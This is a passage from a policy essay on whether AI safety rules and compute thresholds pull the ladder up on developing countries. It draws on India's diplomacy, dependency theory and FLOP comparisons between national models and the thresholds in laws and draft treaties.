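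In one way, India has a better case now than it had in 1974, when the suppliers could say that India had misused what they sold it. According to the Deccan Herald commentary, India was not an explicit target in June 2026, but Indian users lost access along with everyone else.

Harish also asked for some controls, saying that the risks of AI were real and calling its misuse by terrorists a "matter of grave concern". Keeping powerful models from terrorists will probably require someone to decide who may have them, which is what a licensing regime does. India itself licenses exports of sensitive goods and belongs to three groups that coordinate such licences. It seems to object to rules that restrict its own access, or that others use for commercial and strategic gain, which is a defensible position but narrower than opposing export controls as such.

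### A different speech nine days later

Jaishankar sounded much less worried at a technology conference in New Delhi on 3 December. He said the idea that countries would keep technology closed and use it to build regimes was "not what the debate is about anymore". Asianet Newsable's *Jaishankar Warns of Unstable Equilibrium in Global Tech Landscape* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with the secrecy of the nuclear and space ages and mentioned the rise of open-source models. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, he also recalled India's long dispute with the United States over very strict export controls, but called that a different era.

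The two speeches are hard to fully reconcile. Harish spoke to the Security Council on behalf of countries that feel shut out, while Jaishankar's audience included many of India's Western partners. Jaishankar did allow for Harish's complaint. In a post about the speech, quoted in ETV Bharat's *India Must Leverage Its Diversity, Talent And Scale In Global Tech Race* (2026), he wrote that the world may see a "temptation to translate leads into outcomes", but that the spread of technology is "also a leveller".

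If he is right about the levelling, the ladder-pulling objection is much less urgent, because restrictions will leak and followers will find other ways to catch up. His main example was Yemen's Houthi rebels, who he said had used AI to make up for their weakness, but he also cited them as a warning about technology in the wrong hands. Singh had the same difficulty with Pakistan's bomb, since the spread of a technology can seem just when it reaches India but threatening when it reaches someone India fears.

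### Inside Pax Silica

India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant partly to counter China, whose members want secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI requires. The United States launched the group in December 2025 without India, which joined in February 2026 while hosting a summit in New Delhi about sharing AI more widely. Mohan, in *Rapid technological advances will make the world riskier, says Jaishankar*, puts the membership at 26, so most of the developing countries India speaks for are not members.

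Membership already seems to have some value. In June, New Delhi said Washington had promised India continued access to American AI (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). Jaishankar said in December that technology was "already at the centre" of relations with the United States (Laskar, 2026, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*). Harish's November speech also suggested that India wants to join the inner circle. Besides condemning technology denial, he called for more permanent seats on the Security Council, and India has long wanted one.

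A country can criticise a club and still want to join it. India might even do more for other developing countries as a member, because it could object to a rule before the other members agreed on it. But part of India's gain from a promise of access comes from other countries not having one. If the United States rationed its best models and Indian companies got them while Bangladeshi companies did not, India would profit from the kind of exclusion it condemns at the UN.

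India could show that its critique is sincere by asking Pax Silica for rules that benefit non-members. For example, it might propose that no member's government may cut off a developing country's hospitals or banks without notice and a stated reason. It could also open its compute bank to poorer countries on the same terms it gives its own companies. So far, the evidence that India will use its position to help others is mostly speeches and plans, and in 2008 it settled for an exception for itself.

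### The argument inside India

Indian critics question whom the government means when it talks about access for India. Liberation's *India AI Mission*, from the far left, says multinational companies have strategic control of the country's AI programme. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Computer Weekly that with Delhi hotel rooms near $6,000 a night, the summit would probably serve "power and profit". Hotel prices are weak evidence, but the critics' concern is fair, because a deal that suits large Indian companies may do little for a farmer in Madhya Pradesh.

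Mishra (2026) argues in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* that the summit's contradictions could make it harder for India to present itself as an alternative to the American and Chinese models of digital development. The writer in The Indian Express who warned against waiting for AI to trickle down is more concerned about power than about India's standing abroad. He thinks access to the best American models has become a privilege that Washington can grant or withdraw, while cheap Chinese open-weight models draw India toward China. On this view, the next American decision could undo the promise India received in June, so India needs its own chips, electricity and data centres.

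The government's defenders say it is already building India's own AI models. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI, and India’s role in the future of high technology* reports that the state programme supports about 20 general-purpose models, five of which are already released, and that the Indian developer Sarvam AI has attracted substantial domestic investment. These are signs of real activity, but the number of models doesn't show how good they are. The New Indian Express' *As AI becomes new geopolitical tool, India must be a co-creator* calls complete self-reliance unaffordable and impractical. It recommends investing more at home and forming partnerships, such as a new one with France, so that India does not depend on a single supplier.

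Others doubt that India needs sovereign AI, meaning AI it can build and run without foreign suppliers. Business Standard's *Govt's AI strategy problem* argues that Indian companies would not suffer from losing access to frontier models, because those models are expensive and older or open ones are good enough. One of the writers is building a product that analyses millions of Indian court orders, for which low cost matters more than the latest capability. The writers think India would gain more from "compromise, deal-making and alliances". If they are right, "technology denial" does India little harm and Harish's complaint is mostly about status. But a legal database is one of the easier uses for an older model. India had just obtained Anthropic's Mythos model to strengthen its cyber defences, where an older model may miss a flaw that an attacker's newer one finds.

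In practice, the government combines some building with a good deal of bargaining. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) uses the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to support this approach. She concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China. India is unusually well placed to bargain because it accounts for 5.8 percent of the use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, more than any country except the United States. Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have no market of that size, so they have much more to lose if India makes a separate deal.

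## What do dependency theory and digital colonialism add to the objection?

A country can import technology freely, face no legal limit on what it builds, and still stay poor. Dependency theorists, mostly Latin American economists and sociologists writing between about 1950 and 1980, tried to explain why. They thought that countries that export raw materials and buy back finished goods are in a worse position in the world economy, and that ordinary trade tends to keep them there. Critics of large technology companies have since applied the idea to software, data and AI. It supports the ladder-pulling objection by suggesting that remaining a customer for someone else's models is a lasting loss. But it also suggests that much of this loss has nothing to do with safety rules.

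### Falling terms of trade

The economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer each published an early version of the theory in English in May 1950. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2003) defines the thesis as the claim that the prices of raw materials tend to fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures.

In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) used British import and export prices to represent world prices. A given quantity of raw materials could buy only 63 percent as many manufactures in the 1930s as in the 1860s. Productivity seemed to have risen faster in factories than on farms and in mines, so he had reason to expect manufactures to become cheaper relative to raw materials. If manufacturers had passed their cost savings on to buyers, Latin America would have shared in the industrial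 countries' technical progress without industrializing.

His explanation depends on wages and the business cycle. In a boom, raw material prices rise quickly and exporters do well, while workers in the industrial countries win higher wages. Those wages don't fall in the slump that follows, so the pressure to cut costs falls on the suppliers of raw materials, whose workers seldom have strong unions and cannot resist it. Each cycle therefore leaves raw materials a little cheaper relative to manufactures.

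Prebisch illustrates the result with invented numbers. In his example, productivity rises by 20 percent in raw materials and 60 percent in industry. If prices fall in line with costs, both groups of producers can buy 40 percent more finished goods than before. But if industrial incomes rise by 80 percent and raw material incomes by only 20 percent, with the same total output, raw material producers can buy 12 percent more and industrial producers 68 percent more.

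Prebisch's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He regretted that his price indexes ignored improvements in quality, and a machine from 1935 was usually much better than one from 1865. British import prices also included freight, which steamships made far cheaper, so part of the apparent fall in raw material prices may be a fall in shipping costs. And raw material prices rose for years in the 2000s, when China was buying heavily. But Prebisch's mechanism can operate in some markets even if it isn't a general law.

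Prebisch wanted Latin America to industrialise without giving up trade, since exports paid for imported machinery. He also warned against neighbouring countries each setting up the same small industry. Governments that each build a modest national AI model could repeat that mistake.

### Metropolis, satellite and dependent development

The economist Andre Gunder Frank took a more radical view in *The Development of Underdevelopment* (1966), which divides the capitalist world into a metropolis and its satellites. He argues that the rich countries were once undeveloped but never underdeveloped, because underdevelopment came from centuries of unequal relations with the metropolis. Frank finds the same relation inside countries. São Paulo built the largest industrial base in Latin America, but in his account it drained capital from the rest of Brazil. He concludes that poor countries can now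 develop only without most of their ties to the metropolis.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist who later became president, disagreed. In his 1972 article *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, he pointed out that foreign companies were moving into local industry. Manufacturing's share of American direct investment in Latin America rose from 7 percent in 1929 to 34 percent in 1968. Volkswagen and General Motors needed some Latin Americans to prosper enough to buy their cars. Dependency and development were therefore "not contradictory terms". But technology production stayed mostly in the United States and other advanced economies, so a country could grow and still rely on foreign companies for new technology.

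Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in *Dependency and development in Latin America*, distinguish what a country produces from who makes its decisions. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make capital goods, such as machinery, while foreigners still controlled their industrial sectors. China and Cuba had gained some power to decide for themselves without becoming rich. Cardoso and Faletto also stress that outside power works through local groups, some of which gain from the arrangement.

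Cardoso's version of dependency theory fits AI best. A country could grow faster by using AI throughout its banks and ministries, while foreign firms still decided which models it could use and at what price.

### The digital versions

Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019) argues that American companies dominate the Global South because they own the software, hardware and network connections, which lets them collect rent and watch their users. His main case is South Africa. A later essay with the same title reports that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. Pupils who grow up with one company's software may prefer it when they become programmers. Kwet adds that cloud computing takes away the freedom that open-source software gave its users, because the programs now run on a company's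 servers.

Kwet also describes a feedback loop in which the company with the best data builds the best AI service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. The infant-industry argument relies on similar learning by doing, but in Kwet's loop the established firm does most of the learning.

In *Data colonialism*, Couldry and Mejias (2018) are more concerned with what companies take than with who owns the machines. Companies first have to turn daily life into a stream of data, because data does not occur in nature as oil does. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, they write that "it is human life itself that is being appropriated". They call this appropriation colonial because it subjects people to outside powers, and because its defenders claim a superior kind of knowledge, as colonisers did.

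Kwet describes an American empire whose victims are mainly in the Global South. Couldry and Mejias think appropriation happens wherever people are connected, in Ohio as well as Lagos. If an Indian company overtook Google by collecting Indians' data, it would weaken the American control that Kwet describes, but Couldry and Mejias would consider the company another coloniser.

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac address AI researchers. They write about coloniality, the patterns of power and knowledge that outlast colonial rule, and find it in biased systems, badly paid data work, the testing of unproven systems on people with little legal protection, and policies that rich countries write for everyone. They want researchers to question their own assumptions and learn from the communities their systems affect. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's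 AI laboratory, so the criticism came partly from inside a leading developer.

The ladder image doesn't suit all of these critics, because it assumes that poorer countries want to catch up with the leaders. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a 2026 essay written from the perspective of the Global South, argues that they should stop chasing the leaders and "get to another place from here on their own terms". A cap on giant models might do little harm to countries that took this course.

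### From the mine to the model

Dependency theorists would expect poorer countries to supply AI's raw materials and cheap labour and to buy back the finished product. The evidence for this varies along the supply chain.

Minerals are the most familiar link. Kwet says the Democratic Republic of the Congo supplies more than 70 percent of the world's cobalt, though little of it ends up in AI chips. Lithium, another battery metal, is a better test of Prebisch's theory because rich and poor countries both export it. Kwet's figures, from around 2020, put monthly pay in Argentina's mines at as little as $300 to $1,800, compared with around $9,000 for Australian miners. Exporting a raw material alone therefore cannot explain low wages. Wages also depend on productivity, unions and the other jobs open to workers, so the comparison supports Prebisch's point about bargaining power better than his point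 about raw materials.

AI developers also need people to label examples, rate answers and filter out violent or sexual material. Kwet reports that a content moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, after a rise from $1,400, while elite programmers at the big technology companies earned $250,000 or more. These figures are old and concern social media, but moderation is similar to much annotation work. The pay gap proves little because the jobs differ. It matters more whether moderators can bargain for higher pay or learn skills that lead to better work. A company that can move its labelling from Nairobi to Manila has little reason to raise wages in either city.

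Data is a less obvious case of extraction. Bolivia lost the silver that Spain took, whereas a company that copies South African pupils' records leaves the originals behind. The pupils may still lose privacy, and South African firms may lose the chance to build the same service first. Kwet objects that companies take too much data, while Okolo and Raji object that training data contains too little from poorer countries, so the resulting systems often work badly there. Both complaints can be justified, since a company may want to know what Kenyans buy but not want to pay for good training text in Kenyan languages.

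Companies then sell access to the finished models. So far this trade has looked better for buyers than Prebisch's theory would suggest. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply as companies have competed and developers have released open-weight models, so customers in poor countries have shared in the leaders' progress. If only one or two companies sold the strongest models, they could keep much more of the gain as profit.

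The centre also influences other countries' rules. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels Effect", in which European Union standards spread to countries with very different social norms and capacity for enforcement. Bot Populi describes harsher pressure from Washington, which in 2025 threatened India with 50 percent tariffs and pressed it to give up digital services taxes and rules that keep data in the country. Washington also objected to India's purchases of Russian oil, so the tariff threat can't be attributed to data policy alone. Still, the leading AI country was trying to stop a poorer one from regulating, which is the opposite of imposing safety rules on it.

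### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Some critics also say a focus on catastrophic risk crowds out harms that poorer countries already suffer. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives some idea of what African governments worry about. Okolo and Raji list its four kinds of risk as environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values and knowledge. None of the four is specifically about engineered pandemics or AI systems escaping human control.

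Bot Populi argues that catastrophic risk crowded out other concerns at the international AI summits. It says that by the Seoul summit of May 2024 the safety debate "had shrunk" to malicious uses such as chemical and biological weapons, and that later summits never returned to the state's duty to keep AI safe for its people. However, *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, says the same summit shifted attention towards inclusion and the danger of widening inequality. Seoul's agenda covered both subjects, so catastrophic risk did not keep inequality out of the discussion.

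The later summits provide a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms. If it had, those harms should have received more attention once governments lost interest in catastrophe. At the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Uribe Terán, US Vice President J.D. Vance did not dwell on safety and said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space". The vice president of the leading AI country was making part of the ladder-pulling objection. Bot Populi criticizes the New Delhi Declaration, issued a year later, for still relying on "industry-led voluntary measures". Present harms did not get binding rules either, and economic growth seems to have displaced both concerns.

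The charge may be more accurate for individual institutions than for summits. A small regulator in Accra that spent a year reading evaluations of frontier models would have less time to check whether a local lender's algorithm was fair. Research funders face a similar choice. But some safety work helps with both problems, since better protection against hacking would help an African bank both now and in a future crisis.

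### Is "colonialism" a fair word?

The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, named after a 1955 conference of newly independent Asian and African states, argues that the words "empire" and "colonialism" add emotion but little analysis. Colonial rule was hard to miss for the people living under it, whereas most people are unaware of how companies collect their data. Historic empires also traded with local people and ruled through local middlemen, so even they did not simply plunder. And people get pleasure and convenience from the digital services they use.

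The essay adds that more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, where the big technology companies are among the largest, so many users profit from the firms that collect their data. This is a much better reply to Couldry and Mejias than to Kwet, because a family in Ohio is far more likely than one in rural South Africa to own part of Microsoft through a pension fund.

The most serious objection to the word "colonialism" is that colonial powers killed people and seized their land, whereas a South African education department signs a contract with Microsoft and could in principle refuse. That freedom may be worth little if there is only one practical supplier, but we can call that monopoly or dependence without suggesting that Microsoft governs South Africa. "Dependency" is the more accurate term for most of what Kwet describes. It also points to a practical remedy close to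 the one The Ideas Letter favours, which is for states to build enough capacity to use the sovereignty they already have. The essay's example is Brazil, which has confronted Elon Musk's company X and encouraged domestic data centres.

### South Korea, Taiwan and China

Frank's claim that poor countries could develop only by loosening their ties to the metropolis was wrong. South Korea and Taiwan became rich while exporting heavily to the United States and licensing foreign technology. Taiwan's chip manufacturer TSMC, founded in 1987 with the Dutch company Philips as a partner, now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Frank's defenders can reply that both countries were American allies in the Cold War, with aid and market access that few others received, and that their governments guided investment closely. But even on that account, ties to a rich country can help a poor one when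 the terms are good.

The distinction between producing and deciding has lasted better. Kwet counts chip makers among Apple's subordinate suppliers, which is hard to believe of TSMC, because Apple would struggle to find its best chips elsewhere. Yet the United States can restrict TSMC's sales to China, partly because the company uses American machines and software. Taiwan has become a leader in chip making without gaining full control over who can buy its chips.

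China combined independence with trade. It had broken with the Western powers before it opened its economy in the late 1970s, and it kept more control over foreign companies than most poor countries could. The Ideas Letter notes that China's internet controls (the Great Firewall) encouraged Chinese replacements for Silicon Valley's services. This is good evidence that protection can help a digital industry grow. But few countries have a billion potential customers, and the Firewall is also a tool of censorship.

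Kwet denies that China has become a second centre. He cites the economist Sean Starrs, who calculated that among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, American firms earned 76 percent of profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms earned 10 percent. These figures predate the current AI boom. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent, but patent counts are weak evidence of the patents' quality or the income they bring.

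China is already a centre for some countries. Chinese companies own many of the large Congolese cobalt mines and refine most of the world's cobalt, so the American empire Kwet describes gets its minerals largely through China. But China still depends on foreign technology for the best AI chips, whether it makes them or buys them.

### Dependence without a safety regime

If dependence comes from ownership and scale, it would continue even without frontier rules. Microsoft was in South African schools before any government had passed a law on frontier models. A Bot Populi essay says "it is not possible for the majority world to play catch-up", and also criticizes the lack of binding AI rules. It reports that in some countries a single AI chip can cost 60 to 75 percent of a year's GDP per person.

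The ladder-pulling objection assumes that some latecomers would come much closer to the frontier without safety rules. A critic therefore cannot consistently make this objection and also say that the market already makes catching up impossible.

The best reply is that a safety regime can make dependence harder to escape. Prebisch assumed that industrial technique was "at the disposal of those with the capacity and perseverance to assimilate it". South Korea and Taiwan had that chance, but a regime that restricted chips, model weights and published methods would take it away from later countries. Such a regime could also leave them with fewer suppliers. The proposed US-led partnership might leave only one frontier project, whose developer would find it much easier to charge high prices.

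Falling costs would strengthen this reply. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's claim that it trained a strong model for about $6 million, compared with a reported $80 million for one of Meta's. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend. But if training a given model keeps getting cheaper, money may stop being the main obstacle for countries such as India and Brazil, and a legal limit that does not hold them back today could then prevent them from going further.

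## Whom do compute thresholds bind?

The main compute thresholds in law impose duties on developers of very large models but don't forbid anyone to train a model. No known model from India, Brazil or Africa comes near these thresholds. Draft treaties would ban training above a much lower level, which would stop projects for which some developing countries already have enough chips.

### What the laws require

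The European Union has the lowest of the thresholds for frontier models. Once a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on the testing, security and reporting duties described earlier. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that it considers just as risky. The duties apply only to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a Bengaluru company that trained such a model only for Indian customers would not have to meet them.

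The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of models above that level must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Unless they release the model openly, they must also supply technical documentation. These duties are mostly paperwork, but the cost would be a greater burden for a small company in Nairobi than it is for Google.

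California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish basic information about each new model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue of affiliated companies counts towards the $500 million, so an independent start-up could be exempt from the planning requirement while an equally small subsidiary of a conglomerate such as India's Reliance would not be.

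Late amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's law. The two laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds, but New York's gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Another state law, Illinois' SB 315, also puts duties on frontier developers.

### Who is above the lines

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. American companies developed 26 of them, Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two, and the Saudi state oil company Aramco one. The list stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out the strongest current models. Only two have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative.

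Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so Epoch often estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. The estimate for Aramco's model, 1.1 × 10^25, is imprecise, so the model could be on either side of the EU's line.

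More countries appear at a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch's data and was last updated in September 2026, covers 19 countries and Hong Kong. It includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine, but not India, Brazil or any African country. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the United States developed over half of the known large-scale models and China a quarter. Computing power is even more concentrated. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, using Epoch data up to August 2026, attributes nearly all estimated frontier training compute to those two countries.

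India's absence from the list is probably a gap in the data, because its best-known model seems to have taken more than 10^23 FLOP.

### Models from India, Brazil, Africa and the Gulf

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the active parameters.

Sarvam AI's largest model, Sarvam-105B, uses only about 10 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token and was reportedly trained on about 12 trillion tokens. These figures imply roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a fourteenth of the EU's main threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Even if all 105 billion parameters had been active, the total would have been 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still below that EU threshold.

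BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, started smaller. Its first model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters. Even if it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a generous guess, the training would have taken under 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Gulf states are rich latecomers and have used more compute. Training the Emirati model Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Elsewhere, developers have mostly adapted foreign models or built very small ones. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI made Sabiá-65B by training one of Meta's models on about 10 billion more tokens, mainly Portuguese, and this additional training took around 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The South African company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a model for African languages with 0.4 billion parameters, and training it on 2.4 billion tokens took about 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

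The table puts these models on one scale with the legal thresholds and with the limits in three draft treaties.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model or limit |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | InkubaLM (South Africa) |
| 10^21 | regulation begins in the 2023 draft treaty |
| 4 × 10^21 | Sabiá-65B (Brazil), adaptation only |
| 10^22 | monitoring begins in the two 2025 draft treaties |
| under 2 × 10^23 | Param-1 (India) |
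| 7 × 10^23 | Sarvam-105B (India) |
| 10^24 | ban in all three draft treaties |
| 4 × 10^24 | Falcon 180B (UAE) |
| 10^25 | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | Aramco Metabrain (Saudi Arabia) |
| 10^26 | duties in California and New York |
| 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 (United States) |

An African developer could train a model a thousand times larger than InkubaLM without reaching any limit in the table except the one in the 2023 draft. Sarvam could train one ten times larger than its present model and stay under the EU's main threshold.

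BharatGen plans a model with a trillion parameters, but training it may not take frontier compute. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. An Indian model with the same design and amount of training data would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the thresholds for the duties in the EU and California but about three times the limit in the draft treaties.

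### Chips, days and money

An H100, the Nvidia chip that many regulators and researchers use as a yardstick, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second during training. At that rate, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, and 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

India's public pool has grown to a reported 38,000 chips. If they were all H100s working on a single training run, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight days and 10^26 FLOP in about eleven weeks. But the pool mixes several kinds of chip, some much slower than an H100, and companies, universities and government bodies share it across several data centres.

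A more realistic case is the 4,096 H100s that the Indian government allotted to Sarvam for six months. If Sarvam had used them all for one run, it could have passed 10^25 in about ten weeks. At the same rate, training Sarvam-105B would have taken about five days. Developers spend much of their compute on experiments, failed runs and other models, and they seldom get as much useful work from each chip as these estimates assume. Still, India could probably train a model above the EU's threshold if the government gave one developer enough of the pool for long enough, although a model of that size would be far below California's threshold.

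Money is a tighter limit for most countries. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the chips for a training run cost about $14,000 at 10^22 FLOP, $1.4 million at 10^24, $14 million at 10^25 and $140 million at 10^26, before salaries, data and experiments. If complying with the EU's duties cost a developer $1 million, that would add about 7 percent to the cost of a run just above 10^25 but less than 1 percent to one above 10^26. As in the toy model, the same duties raise the follower's costs by a larger share, but an increase of 7 percent would rarely determine whether a country trains a model.

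### Bans in the draft treaties

The draft treaties are much stricter because they are meant to prevent superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which also published the draft treaty discussed in the comparison with nuclear weapons. That treaty contains the same ban.

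Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. They also wanted to leave a margin because they expect better methods to make models of a given size more capable. When they wrote, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

The ban would bind the leading companies too, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. But existing models would be grandfathered, so American companies could keep running models like Grok-3, which took 460 times as much compute as any new Indian model could legally use. Sarvam would have almost no room to grow, since its largest model is already at seven-tenths of the limit. An Indian company could instead use an older foreign model if the model's owner sold access or had released the weights.

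A country could also adapt such a model, but the MIRI drafts ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. This would limit a developer adapting a model with 70 billion active parameters to about 240 billion tokens, which is plenty for many national languages. A regional project with a larger collection of text, such as one covering most of Latin America, would have to leave some of it out or choose a smaller model.

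Under the text by Scher and colleagues, a developer would need permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its training data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would come to the data centre, and training could not start until both had approved it in writing. If BharatGen wanted to repeat its Param-1 run, a Chinese official could stop a publicly funded Indian project. Indian ministers would find this hard to accept even if they shared MIRI's fears.

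The MIRI draft discussed earlier is easier on smaller countries. Developers report the run to an international agency and can go ahead if the agency doesn't answer within 30 days. The agency may extend the deadline as often as it likes, but a government can appeal against excessive delay. Both versions allow exceptions above 10^24 for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The permission rule would cover a lot of ordinary research. A university with $14,000 of rented computing time could cross 10^22 FLOP, and the definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and large searches for the best settings. Scher and colleagues note that 16 H100s could reach that level in 7.3 days. Their figure is less than half the 18 days calculated above because they assume a faster, less precise number format. A graduate student in Nairobi or São Paulo could easily cross the line on purpose,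 for a project unrelated to superintelligence, even if Scher and colleagues are right that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident.

In the same drafts, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. A university with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be covered. With newer chips, even one server can be enough, because eight of Nvidia's B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and would update the register every 90 days.

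The owner would keep the chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. This arrangement would be harder for a university with poor internet connections in a country with few data centres. The drafts also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of an international airport, which would be harder in such a country too.

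*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) would also ban models above 10^24 FLOP, but it treats incumbents and latecomers more equally because it prohibits possessing and using such models as well as developing them. An American company could not keep GPT-4, which Epoch estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, while India was forbidden to build a rival. Fewer incumbents would sign a treaty that made them give up models they already had.

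Miotti's draft is harsher towards small developers. Regulation begins at 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in under two days for about $1,400 at the rental price assumed above. It covers users as well as developers. Sabiá-65B was never near the frontier, but its adaptation alone took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so a Brazilian law firm using it might have to show that it followed the rules. The suggested safeguards include outside audits and risk assessments, which governments could presumably keep light for small models.

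### Are thresholds a barrier to local innovation?

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that compute thresholds already hurt the Global South. They write that thresholds used as the main trigger for oversight become "a barrier to entry for local innovation" and force these countries to depend on software and infrastructure from the Global North. They also argue that small laboratories, unlike large firms, often cannot afford reporting, secure facilities and outside evaluation.

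If this is true of the thresholds in law, they should have made some local projects more expensive or kept them from starting. Gupta and Reddie do not name any such projects, and given the figures above, there are unlikely to be many. The EU's main threshold would apply to Sarvam only if it offered a model in Europe trained with 14 times the compute of its largest training run. A high compute threshold exempts small developers. Without one, a law on general-purpose models would have to cover InkubaLM or exempt it some other way.

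A threshold could still discourage investors who expect a company to cross it later. This effect would be hard to detect because the company would never grow, but it would matter mainly for the few latecomers planning very large models.

Much of *The LLM Mirage* is about American export controls. Its best example is a short-lived rule from January 2025 that would have rationed advanced chips by country. Such a rule can stop a project of any size, because the developer may not get the chips at all. The barrier claim is convincing for such rules and for the draft treaties, under which a $14,000 experiment could need two foreign signatures. It is not convincing for a Californian duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP.

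Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute is a poor measure of danger because small, specialised systems can be very effective. The Ukrainian military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. But if such small models can do important work, a threshold far above them leaves local developers free to build many useful systems, which further weakens the claim.

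Gupta and Reddie would instead test what a system can do, whatever its size, and ask anyone who deploys or exports advanced capabilities to show that doing so doesn't materially increase risk. This might catch more of the dangerous systems, but it could be worse for latecomers. A start-up in Accra with a small chemistry model would be exempt under every compute threshold now in law, but under this proposal it might have to prove that the model could not help anyone make a poison. Gupta and Reddie admit that centralised testing can become a bottleneck and favour those with privileged access to it.

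### A fixed line in a growing field

The best argument that compute thresholds will hold back latecomers is that more developers will cross any fixed line as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or were the best of their time. It projects about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 61 in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one.

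Most of these models would be far behind the frontier. In Epoch's central projection, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. If that growth starts from Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run would pass 9 × 10^29 FLOP by February 2030, nearly ten thousand times California's threshold. A law written for the few most powerful developers would then also apply to developers with about one ten-thousandth of their compute.

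If India's largest run grew at the same rate from Sarvam's 7 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2026, it would cross the EU's threshold in late 2027 and California's in the spring of 2029. Indian companies would then face duties that American companies did not face when they trained models of that size. Those duties would add a modest expense, but the treaty limit would stop Indian developers within months.

Legislators could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier advances, and the Commission already has the power to change the EU's figure. But the compute needed for a given level of ability falls over time, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. Suppose that training a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon takes 10^26 FLOP today. Three years later, a developer could get the same ability with about 4 × 10^24. If regulators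 had meanwhile raised the threshold by a factor of 4.6 each year, it would be at almost 10^28, and the developer could train a dangerous model with less than a thousandth of the compute that triggers any duty.

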